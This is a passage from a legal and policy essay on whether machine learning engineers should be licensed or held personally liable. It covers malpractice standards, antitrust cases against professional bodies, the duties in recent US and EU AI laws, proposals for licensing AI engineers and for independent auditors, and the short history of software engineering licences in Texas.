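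Choi favours that rule, strict liability, for AI at present. Under it, engineers cannot defend themselves by showing that they followed the profession's usual practice. His view that AI is not essential is the part of his argument most likely to have become outdated since early 2024, and he expected it to change. Once AI becomes essential, he would have courts defer to custom only where experts cannot agree on a standard.

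The choice between these standards matters a great deal to AI companies. Rebecca Crootof's 2024 review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review each other's work, applies both to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Under reasonable care, OpenAI could face heavy liability for misuse such as phishing or instructions for making weapons, because it had foreseen these risks and in March 2023 published its efforts to reduce them. A jury could find those efforts inadequate. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could reply that it was doing more than most similar companies, and it might win. Crootof agrees with Choi about strict liability for now but finds his tests vague, since "substantial" uncertainty and "essential" service could mean almost anything. A judge chooses the standard, and that choice is hard to undo once other courts follow it. Crootof suggests that courts could defer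 to professionals on some AI development decisions but not others.

Chinmayi Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), takes a more favourable view of malpractice. She wants the law to treat AI engineers as licensed professionals now, and sees malpractice claims as a way to hold them to standards they write together. Choi would wait until AI becomes essential, but Sharma thinks the duty to the public is already strong enough to justify the change. If a licensing body had written demanding standards, malpractice law would enforce them. Without such a body, and with few agreed norms on when a model is safe to release, deferring to custom would excuse most of what developers do. Choi's case for strict liability therefore looks stronger until somebody sets those norms.

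### An exemption won from Congress

In 2003 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the banking regulators to write rules against identity theft. The resulting "Red Flags" rule, issued in 2007, required banks and other "creditors" to have a written programme for spotting and responding to warning signs, such as a forged identity document. The FTC took "creditor" to include anyone who provides a service and bills for it later, which covers most lawyers, doctors and accountants.

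The American Bar Association, the voluntary national body for lawyers, sued the FTC in 2009. It argued that the states regulate lawyers and that Congress had never clearly told the FTC to do so. A federal appeals court had already stopped the FTC from applying financial privacy rules to lawyers on similar grounds in 2005. The district court ruled for the association. The national bodies for accountants and doctors also sued, and the FTC repeatedly postponed enforcement.

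Congress settled the matter in December 2010 with the Red Flag Program Clarification Act, which limits "creditor" mainly to businesses that regularly use credit reports, supply information to credit agencies or lend money. It excludes those who merely advance expenses connected with a service they provide. In 2011 the appeals court dismissed the lawyers' case as moot and vacated the ruling they had won, so their lasting protection came from the Act.

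The Act names no profession. A law firm that regularly checked clients' credit before agreeing to be paid later could still fall under the rule, and the FTC kept the power to add other creditors whose accounts carry a foreseeable risk of identity theft. Even so, professional bodies got a safety rule narrowed within about three years of its publication. Theory predicts resistance to such a rule, because its cost fell on members' own practices while its benefit was spread thinly among clients.

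Machine learning engineers would find this harder to copy. The lawyers could argue that state courts already supervised them, and they have also argued this against the Securities and Exchange Commission. Machine learning engineers have no such supervisor, and exempting them would leave their employers' duties under AI laws unchanged.

### Boards run by practitioners

American states usually leave occupational licensing to boards that practitioners often control. Federal antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain competition, but it does not normally apply to a state acting as a government. Boards of practitioners long assumed that this immunity covered them too.

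Six of the eight members of the North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners were practising dentists elected by other dentists. In about 2003, non-dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices. The board then sent at least 47 official letters ordering people to stop. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, although state law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry. The non-dentists left the market. Eight of the ten dentists who served on the board in the period at issue had earned substantial fees from whitening.

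In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the board was not immune from antitrust law. A board controlled by practitioners active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not compete in that market, must review the substance of the board's decisions, and must have the power to veto or change them. The dissenting justices thought the board was immune because it was a state agency, however the state chose to fill its seats.

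A state that let machine learning engineers run their own licensing board would therefore need officials to check its decisions, or a majority of members from outside the trade. But antitrust law applies only to boards that restrict competition, so it can limit the excessive entry barriers that Leland predicted. It does little about lenient discipline, such as a dental board ignoring complaints about dangerous dentistry.

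### Codes defended as safety measures

Voluntary bodies do not have state immunity from antitrust law, but for a time some claimed that the law did not apply to the learned professions at all. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in 1975, in a case about lawyers' minimum fees. Engineers then tried a defence based on safety.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that the resulting badly designed buildings and bridges would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and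 that a private body could not defend a restraint of trade by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The court also upheld an order forbidding the society to state in its official policies that competitive bidding was unethical.

The argument could still succeed with a legislature. The Brooks Act of 1972 already required federal agencies to choose architects and engineers by their qualifications and negotiate the fee afterwards, which is much the same policy that the society could not impose on its members.

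Codes that deal directly with safety are easier to defend, and the court accepted that ethical rules may promote competition. Antitrust law would probably not prevent ACM from telling members to report dangerous defects. A rule against running safety tests for less than a set fee would almost certainly be illegal.

A collective refusal to cooperate with outside checks is also legally risky. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, who wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and harm patients. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FTC's order against them. If independent engineers who compete for testing work agreed to withhold test results from the companies paying for an audit, they could face the same antitrust objection.

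### Members who serve their employers

In the 1970s the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a safety code for boilers that 46 states and nearly all Canadian provinces had written into law. One provision required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until a small company called Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay and won an important customer.

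A McDonnell & Miller vice president, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met with the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and together they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay would be acceptable. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the reply. Sent on ASME's letterhead in 1971, the reply suggested that such a device might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the safety code.

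In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, with triple damages, for its volunteers' scheme against Hydrolevel. ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, but the volunteers had acted with the authority that ASME appeared to give them. The majority called ASME in effect "an extra-governmental agency" and reasoned that it would watch its volunteers more carefully if it had to pay.

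In this case, two members threatened an external safety standard by using its official interpretation to help an employer, without having to change the code. The same could happen with AI standards, because the engineers best able to interpret a test for dangerous abilities will often work for the companies that must pass it.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies paid for 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting against approving plastic tubing for electrical wires. They won 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held that the immunity for lobbying a legislature does not cover influencing a private standards body, even when governments routinely adopt the body's code.

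### What an association of machine learning engineers would have

An American association of machine learning engineers could freely campaign today against a law requiring testing, or for one that gave its members work. Since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned for laws harmful to truckers, the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law does not punish people for jointly asking the government for a law, even a self-serving one. The association could also publish a code and expel members who broke it, as long as the code did not fix prices or shut out competitors.

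A professional body of machine learning engineers would have partial protection from antitrust damages if it wrote technical standards. Under a 2004 statute, an organisation that develops standards openly, with balanced interests and a right of appeal, can register with the government and pay actual rather than triple damages if it loses an antitrust case. IEEE develops standards this way. The statute does not cover the individuals and companies who take part, so people in the position of James and Hardin would still face triple damages.

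A collective refusal to work is legally more doubtful. American antitrust law exempts employees who act through a union in disputes about pay and working conditions, but a professional body is not a union, and a refusal to sign safety reports may not count as such a dispute. Independent contractors have less protection. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. Engineers who gained no money from a refusal would have a better defence than those lawyers.

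The other protections would need new law. For courts to judge its members by their own customs, the association would have to persuade judges to abandon decades of decisions about software, or state legislatures to change the rule. Engineers could safely use a licensing board to exclude competitors only if a state created and supervised it. An exemption like the lawyers' would need a statute or a favourable court ruling, and engineers would first need a rule that applied to them personally. In England, however, courts ask whether a responsible body of people with the same skill would have accepted what the defendant did, and they do not reserve that test for licensed professions. A machine learning engineer in London could try to rely on custom without a change in the law, although a judge may reject a practice that does not withstand logical analysis.

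## What AI laws and licensing proposals say about engineers and firms

The main AI laws seldom hold engineers personally responsible, so engineers seldom need a defence such as professional custom under these laws. The laws place duties and fines on the companies that develop AI. Individual engineers appear mostly as employees whom the law protects when they report a danger, or as people named on a document.

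### Whom four AI laws bind

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom regulators can fine | Largest fine | Where individuals appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024. Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to fine their providers in August 2026 | Providers, deployers and others in the supply chain | For general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Human overseers, signatories, whistleblowers |
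| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | Whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Named contacts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers | The same as New York | Whistleblowers, named contacts, the lead auditor |

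The three American laws share much of their wording. A frontier developer is a person who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The amended New York text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines "person" to include an individual, so an engineer working alone could in theory be a frontier developer. But the main penalties apply only to large developers, and no engineer has that much revenue.

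Legislators in two of these states cut the fines before the laws took effect. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, late changes to SB 53 reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. New York's amendments, which the governor signed in March 2026, cut both of that state's maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation could originally have cost a developer $10 million, and a later one $30 million. Illinois went further than both states by requiring audits, and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the bill will bind, supported it.

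A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. It must follow that framework or face a fine. This resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described, except that no official has to approve the framework first. The framework must also cover how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A test method published by IEEE could qualify, so these laws give professional bodies some influence. But the company would only have to describe its approach to the method, and might use very little of it.

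The whistleblower rules help individual engineers most. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the Act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Act protects reports to the state emergency agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Professional bodies are not on the list, so an engineer who told only ACM's ethics committee about a faked safety test could not rely on this protection.

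California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section, although the state's general employment law protects people who report violations. If an attorney general sued a developer under any of these laws, the developer's engineers would probably be the most useful witnesses, because they know which tests it ran.

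The EU's Act also treats an individual who sells an AI system under their own name as a provider, with a provider's duties, but it does not treat a company's employees this way. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone at the provider must sign a declaration, with their name and job, that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Overseeing a system or signing the declaration does not expose an employee to the Act's fines.

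Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the sponsors has since outlined a version in which stricter state laws would remain in force. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

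### Individual fines in China and Britain

China and Britain already have laws that punish individuals for a company's failures. China's 2023 measures on generative AI set no fines of their own and refer violations to existing laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law. In serious cases, that law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for the company, and 100,000 to 1 million yuan for the people directly responsible. Regulators can also temporarily bar those people from senior posts. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan under this and two other laws. It fined the chairman and the president 1 million yuan each, about $150,000. "Directly responsible" could cover an engineer, but in this case the regulator chose the two top executives.

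Britain's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank managed its outsourced IT work properly. Britain's other main financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff.

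The regulators in this regime approve the managers and decide on penalties, and no professional body is involved. A government could copy it for AI by requiring each large developer to name an executive responsible for model safety. That would make one person accountable without the need to define who counts as a machine learning engineer.

### Fining a company and penalising an engineer

| | Company | Engineer |
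|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can see results from every team, if staff pass them up | Knows one part closely and may notice a fault first |
| Control | Sets the budget, the timetable and the release date | Can object, refuse or report |
| Ability to pay | Billions of dollars | A salary and savings |
| Mobility | Must obey local law wherever it sells | Can change employer or country |
| Indemnification | Usually bears its own fines | The employer may pay |
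| Deterrence | Depends on how the fine compares with the gain | Strong if a career is at stake, weak if only an insured sum is |

For a developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the RAISE Act's largest fine for a first violation, $1 million, equals less than eight minutes of revenue. The $3 million maximum for a later violation equals about 23 minutes. Under the EU's AI Act, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

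The American fines are too small to matter much by themselves. If a required safety test delayed a release by one day and the company lost 1% of that day's revenue, the loss would be about $1.8 million, more than the first fine. But a company has other reasons to comply, because a public case could put off customers and invite lawsuits, and several violations could bring several fines.

Fining engineers would not solve this if their employers paid the fines. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, generally requires employers to reimburse employees for losses from following the employer's directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company pay the fine of an employee who acted in good faith.

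A lost licence is harder to compensate for than a fine. Suppose, for illustration, that losing it cuts an engineer's pay by $200,000 a year for 15 years. The total is $3 million, or about $2.1 million in today's money at a 5% discount rate. A 10% chance of losing the licence would then cost the engineer about $210,000 on average, more than a $100,000 bonus for signing off on a test that was never run. A 10% chance of a $50,000 fine would cost $5,000 on average, much less than the bonus, even if the engineer had to pay it.

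The company could offer to replace the lost pay too, since $3 million is less than half an hour of its revenue. But it would have to promise in advance to reward misconduct, and it could not restore the engineer's right to do the work. The example also assumes that the engineer could not find similar work abroad or in a job that needed no licence. An engineer who could would lose much less. A penalty this heavy might also lead careful engineers to avoid any job that required a signature.

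One can reasonably argue that individual penalties are unnecessary if the company's fine is high enough, because the company will then supervise its own staff. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell objected in 1993 that the worst a company can usually do to an employee is dismiss them, which may not deter someone who stands to gain a lot. I think the argument is still strong for the largest AI developers, because they can afford fines far above the American limits and a legislature could raise those limits without creating a profession. Personal liability would add most where an engineer or manager hides a problem from the rest of the company.

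### The industrial exemption

If a state licensed machine learning engineers, the requirement might still not cover most of those who work for large companies. Every US state requires a licence for people who offer engineering services to the public, but most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, a rule known as the industrial exemption. California's version, which excludes civil engineering, covers employees of manufacturing, research and development and other industrial corporations when their work relates to the corporation's own products, systems or services. Training a model for the company's own chatbot would fit that description well.

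The usual justification for exempting companies' engineers from licensing is that customers deal with the company, which is liable if the product injures them. But the exemption also means that nobody with an independent duty to the public has to check the work. In 2018 a gas company in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts replaced an old main using a plan that overlooked the sensors controlling the pressure. Gas surged into homes, and the explosions and fires killed one person. No licensed engineer had reviewed the plan, because the state exempted utilities. Federal accident investigators recommended ending that exemption, and Massachusetts began requiring a licensed engineer's seal on gas plans.

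A licensing law for AI would therefore need to override the exemption explicitly. Employers would have good reason to oppose that provision, because it would give some of their staff a duty that outranks the company's instructions.

### Sharma's licence

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma proposes a licence mainly for engineers employed by companies. Anyone building commercial AI products would need one, but academic researchers and open-source contributors would not. A federal board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but Sharma leaves the board to decide on data preparation and testing. If the board excluded testing, people who run legally required safety tests might not need a licence.

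The board and the professional associations would then write technical and ethical standards for each field of use. Sharma's model is the American Psychiatric Association's manual for diagnosing mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to write. She finds ACM's code sparse by comparison. A six-year effort begun when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would not finish until late 2028, so the standards would need frequent revision.

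Disciplinary tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public, and their penalties would range from censure and retraining to loss of the licence. Whoever gave a product final approval would be responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to adversarial testing. Sharma takes this rule from the 1981 collapse of the walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part of the design, but the American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee decided that the engineer whose seal approved the design was responsible for all of it.

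The licence would also help engineers refuse an employer's orders. If the profession banned the open release of highly capable models, Sharma argues, Meta could not make its engineers release one, because that would be malpractice. She expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, and to avoid putting staff in positions that lead to claims. The insurance would reduce the financial penalty for the engineer, so deterrence would have to come mainly from the risk of losing the licence.

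Sharma accepts that a profession may lower its own standards, enforce them weakly or shut out newcomers, and she proposes a safeguard against each. She thinks doctors weakened their standards by turning to state legislatures, which wrote medical guidelines into law and limited lawsuits. She therefore wants Congress to refuse to write a standard of care into law. To prevent weak enforcement, she would fund the board generously, make its proceedings more open and give enforcement powers to a separate agency such as the FTC. To keep entry open, she would give the board equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers, and rely on antitrust law if that failed.

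The first safeguard fits badly with external safety standards. A profession that wanted to resist outside rules would also ask Congress to let its members define good practice. The other safeguards would limit that freedom, since outsiders would hold half the seats and a federal agency could punish offenders the profession preferred to forgive. Whether the profession supported or blocked testing laws would depend a good deal on how active that agency was.

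### The AI Architect

A narrower proposal, from a group at University College Dublin, would license only the people who approve systems. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines first suggested it in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (2020), and NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur set it out more fully in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023). The law would require certain AI systems to be approved by an "AI Architect", a protected title for members of a new statutory profession. Other developers could still work without a licence.

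The architect would act at set points during a system's development and again at its deployment. The job would include checking the data and making sure the company follows good practice. Architects would also vouch for the explanations people receive, because a company may prefer a misleading one, as when a bank hides its real reason for refusing a loan. They would return if the system changed substantially.

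The architect's duties to the public would come before those to the employer. NiFhaolain and colleagues compare this with in-house solicitors, whose employer is in effect their only client but whose professional rules still put the public interest first. An employer could not lawfully dismiss an architect for carrying out these duties. The architect would carry indemnity insurance and could lose the right to practise for misconduct.

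The researchers searched an EU database and found 229 regulated professions in Ireland, 69 of which must carry indemnity insurance. All 69 involve risks to people's health, safety or rights, which AI can also harm. That is a fair argument for putting AI in the same category, but it doesn't show that licensing approvers would make AI safer. The researchers suggest testing this by comparing projects that had an architect with earlier ones that ended in human rights breaches. Governments could start by requiring an architect for every AI system they buy, much as BCS wants registration for public-sector technology posts.

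The protection from dismissal goes further than the American whistleblower laws, which help an engineer who reports a danger but do not stop the release. It may also be the hardest part to enforce. Courts and tribunals often award a wrongly dismissed employee money rather than reinstatement, and a rich developer can afford that. A developer could also hire architects who rarely refuse, or move one who does to another project. The law could reduce the temptation to remove an architect by keeping a refusal in force after the architect leaves, until an independent reviewer has considered it.

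### Large teams, junior staff and AI agents

A structural engineer can check the calculations behind a walkway, but nobody can check a large AI model in the same way, because many people work on it and some of its abilities become apparent only after training. Sharma's rule makes clear who is responsible, but that person may have had no means of verifying the work. Each of the AI Architect's signatures would cover a smaller step that one person can examine, such as the test results before release, but a problem involving two steps could be missed. For example, one architect might approve the data and another the tests, without either asking whether those tests suited a model trained on that data.

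Deciding who needs a licence would also be difficult. NiFhaolain and colleagues note that every Canadian province and territory reserves the title of software engineer, but each regulates the work under its own law. Engineers Canada, the national body for the provincial regulators, has had trouble with this because software engineering overlaps with ordinary software development. Licensing approvers would avoid much of the problem, because the law would only have to list the systems that need an approver's signature.

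Both schemes create a person who can be blamed. A company that needs a signature may give the task to a junior engineer who has seen only part of the evidence and is afraid to refuse. The RAISE Act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person was responsible for a harm, though courts ordinarily hold employers liable for what their employees do at work. Sharma's rule would protect junior engineers if the final approver were always senior. A law could ensure this by accepting signatures only from people with the authority to stop a release.

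AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write much of the code in AI companies. If they produce 50,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour, checking one day's output would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working a full day. Licensing everyone who writes code would therefore miss a growing share of the work. Licensing the people who approve the code would work better, because a person can still be responsible for what the agents may do and which tests their code must pass, much as American lawyers are already responsible for the unlicensed assistants they supervise. But approvers would need some evidence that did not come from the agents.

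Agents also weaken the profession's power to refuse. If engineers declined to build a dangerous system, the company could assign more of the work to agents, unless the law required a human signature. Agents affect companies' duties much less, because a developer is whoever trains the model, however much of the work its agents do.

### Auditors and evaluators inside laboratories

From 2028, a large developer covered by the Illinois Act must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with its framework and its publication duties. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to view them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results, and the developer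 must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

This signature is the closest thing in the three state laws to an engineer's seal, but it has much less force. It comes once a year, often after the models are already on sale, and a bad report does not stop a release. It certifies that the developer complied with its own framework and the Act, not that its models are safe. The Act penalizes the developer but sets no penalty for an auditor who signs carelessly, though the auditor could still face claims under other laws.

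The Illinois Act does not require auditors to hold a licence, but they must show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditing has no standards as settled as the long-established ones in financial auditing. Whoever writes the first widely accepted standards for AI audits could therefore decide much of what the law means in practice. That could be a professional body, the auditing firms or the developers. The Daily Herald reported that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit after several parties, including Anthropic, raised concerns.

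The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that has caused trouble in accounting. AI auditors may depend even more on their clients, because few companies meet both the computing and the revenue thresholds. An auditor with four or five possible clients would take a serious risk by failing one of them.

Some developers have given outside evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI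 can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Embedded evaluators can probably learn more than an auditor who visits once a year. But they depend on terms they negotiated with the developer, which don't give them the power to stop a release. They also work beside people who may later offer them jobs. A professional body could set common rules for evaluators in every laboratory, such as how long they must wait before joining a company they have assessed. Those rules would bind people only if a law or the developers' contracts referred to them.

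## Case histories from computing: the Texas licence, ACM's refusal and Kenya's bills

Proposals to license AI engineers have a precedent in software. In June 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers, and ACM and the IEEE Computer Society disagreed over whether to help. Very few people took up the licence. Later attempts to control who may work in computing in Kenya, and what software developers may call themselves in Alberta, also met strong opposition.

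### Texas asks for help

Since 1937, Texas had required anyone who used "engineer" as a professional title to hold a licence. By the 1990s many programmers called themselves software engineers, and companies were issuing certificates such as "Microsoft Certified System Engineer". The Texas Board of Professional Engineers began to consider licensing software engineers in 1997. Some of its members at first thought software engineering was a branch of electrical engineering. A committee from the state's computing community advised the board and played a large part in writing the definition of software engineering practice that the board adopted.

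The board also asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define what its licensing exams should test. The two societies had worked together since 1993 on turning software engineering into a profession. White and Simons (2002), in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, list the projects the societies began: a code of ethics, model courses and a written "body of knowledge" that every software engineer should have. Since 1998 a joint committee, the Software Engineering Coordinating Committee, had run this work.

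ACM set up an advisory panel on licensing in March 1999. Allen, Hawthorn and Simons (2000) describe its discussions in *Not Now, Not Like This*. The Texas board's representatives told the panel that licensing software engineers would assure public safety. The panel agreed that no test could show that those who passed it would never write a program that endangered the public. An engineer who signs a building design can check it against a building code, but programs had no such codes. The panel also expected little effect on safety because the Texas scheme covered consultants but, under the industrial exemption, not employees of the companies that make safety-critical systems.

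A minority of the panel thought states would license software engineers whatever ACM did, so ACM should help them do it properly. Some members also hoped licensing would push the field to mature. The majority feared that ACM's involvement would mislead people into believing that somebody knew how to make software safe. ACM's governing Council sided with the majority in May 1999, calling licensing premature and unlikely to improve software quality. ACM stopped helping with the exam and asked the Texas board to remove its name from the board's website.

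ACM stayed on the joint committee for another year. Its Council then decided that the committee had become too closely tied to the Texas licence, and ACM left in June 2000. The IEEE Computer Society continued the work and published a guide to the software engineering body of knowledge in 2004.

ACM expected a great deal of an exam. Medical and legal exams are meant to keep out people who lack basic knowledge, and none guarantees that a person who passes will never harm anyone. It would have been fairer to ask whether licensed software engineers would make fewer dangerous mistakes than unlicensed ones. ACM could not have known the answer, because nobody had licensed software engineers before Texas did.

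### The task force on safety-critical software

ACM asked a task force to study software whose failure can kill people, and to consider every way of protecting the public from such failures. The members included a specialist in certifying aircraft software, a lawyer, an expert in ethics and a vice president of Guidant, which made implantable medical devices. They concluded unanimously that licensing software engineers as professional engineers would be neither practical nor effective. Knight and Leveson, who chaired the task force, explain why in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002).

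Many of their objections concern the existing licence. Candidates had to pass an eight-hour exam on engineering fundamentals, half of it on subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Preparing for it would leave them little time to study computing. The examiners took about three years to update an exam, and they used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had gone to court over the marking of other kinds. In most states the licence lasted for life. It was valid only in the state that issued it, although companies sold software nationwide. Most states charged $80 to $200 a year, so an engineer who needed a licence in all 50 would have paid roughly $4,000 to $10,000 a year.

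A legislature could have met most of these objections by creating a separate licence with its own exam. Knight and Leveson also asked who would need a licence, since testers, designers, coders and managers all contribute to a safety-critical system. Their description of civil engineering suggests an answer. Where a state agency must approve a design, only the person who authorises it for submission needs a licence, however many people worked on it. The Dublin proposal for an AI Architect uses the same idea. Knight and Leveson doubted that such approval would make software safe, partly because in most states engineering licences don't specify a speciality, and holders judge for themselves what they are competent to approve.

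The task force also argued that a licence would expose engineers to malpractice claims, which American courts had so far rejected. Insurance premiums in some professions ran as high as $50,000 a year. Over time, juries and insurers might have more say than engineers over what counted as good practice, and practices that reduced the risk of a lawsuit might make software less safe. This is a serious argument about safety, but rejecting licences also protects ACM's members from being sued.

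Knight and Leveson listed alternatives to licensing that might work better and deserved study, including government regulation and oversight, technical standards, pressure from insurers, and independent inspection and certification of software. Several of these would be external safety standards, so the task force that advised against licensing software engineers was open to outside rules on the software.

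### The exam that few people took

On 14 May 2002, nearly four years after the vote, the Texas board's website listed 44 licensed engineers whose speciality was software. They worked for companies such as IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, for universities and for government. A waiver let applicants skip both of the usual exams if they had practised for 12 or 16 years, depending on their degree, and had endorsements from enough licensed engineers.

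Kennedy and Vardi (2002), in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, reported that the licence had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". Both taught at Rice, in Houston, and had been sceptical from the start, fearing that students would want a degree that led to a licence and that universities would have to hand control of their courses to outside accreditors. In four years, no student had asked them about licensing. Rice did rename its software engineering course "software construction".

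Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006. Applicants then had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering until a software exam existed. *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), from the magazine of the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes how the society formed a consortium with the IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA (IEEE's American policy arm) and the Texas board to create the software exam. From 2007 the consortium worked with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which sets the states' licensing exams, and candidates first took the software exam in 2013.

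In its first five sittings, according to NCEES, the exam drew 81 candidates, an average of about 16 a year in a country with more than a million software developers. NSPE compared the number of people who took each of the once-a-year exams for the first time in April 2017:

| Exam | First-time candidates, April 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
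| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. The committee reviewing the software exam considered whether the numbers could grow, then recommended ending the exam. The board agreed in February 2018, and the April 2019 sitting was the last.

IEEE-USA partly blamed the exam on engineering fundamentals, which every candidate had to pass first and many competent software engineers had not studied for. The ACM task force had pointed out the same problem. Tim Miller, who ran the exams at NCEES, said few people with software engineering degrees were taking even the fundamentals exam, and he thought it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the work.

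Miller's reason probably mattered more. The other engineers in the table also had to pass the fundamentals exam, yet chemical engineers turned up in much larger numbers. A software engineer without a licence could do almost any job that a licensed one could, so the exam led to a licence that few employers asked for. If a law had allowed only licensed engineers to approve pacemaker software, for example, manufacturers would have had to make sure that some of their staff passed.

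The effect of ACM's refusal is hard to judge. Kennedy and Vardi gave it a good deal of credit for heading off a harmful trend. But ACM did not stop Texas from issuing licences or the consortium from producing a national exam, and demand for the exam was so weak that it might have failed even with ACM's support.

### Alberta's dispute over a title

Canadian engineering regulators have more power than the computing societies, and they have used it against software companies. Provincial law makes "engineer" a protected title. The Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA) licenses its members and enforces the rule in that province. Engineering bodies had earlier sued the Memorial University of Newfoundland for running a software engineering programme outside its engineering faculty.

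In July 2022 all 12 provincial and territorial regulators declared that nobody could use "software engineer", "computer engineer" or similar titles without a licence. APEGA had already begun legal action against Jobber, an Edmonton company that makes software for home-service businesses. Taproot Edmonton's *Tech leaders seek easing of rules around 'software engineer' designation* (2022) reports that in October more than 60 people signed an open letter asking Alberta's premier to intervene. They argued that companies could not recruit well without a title used by employers worldwide. The signatories included the founders of AltaML, a machine learning company, and Cam Linke of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute.

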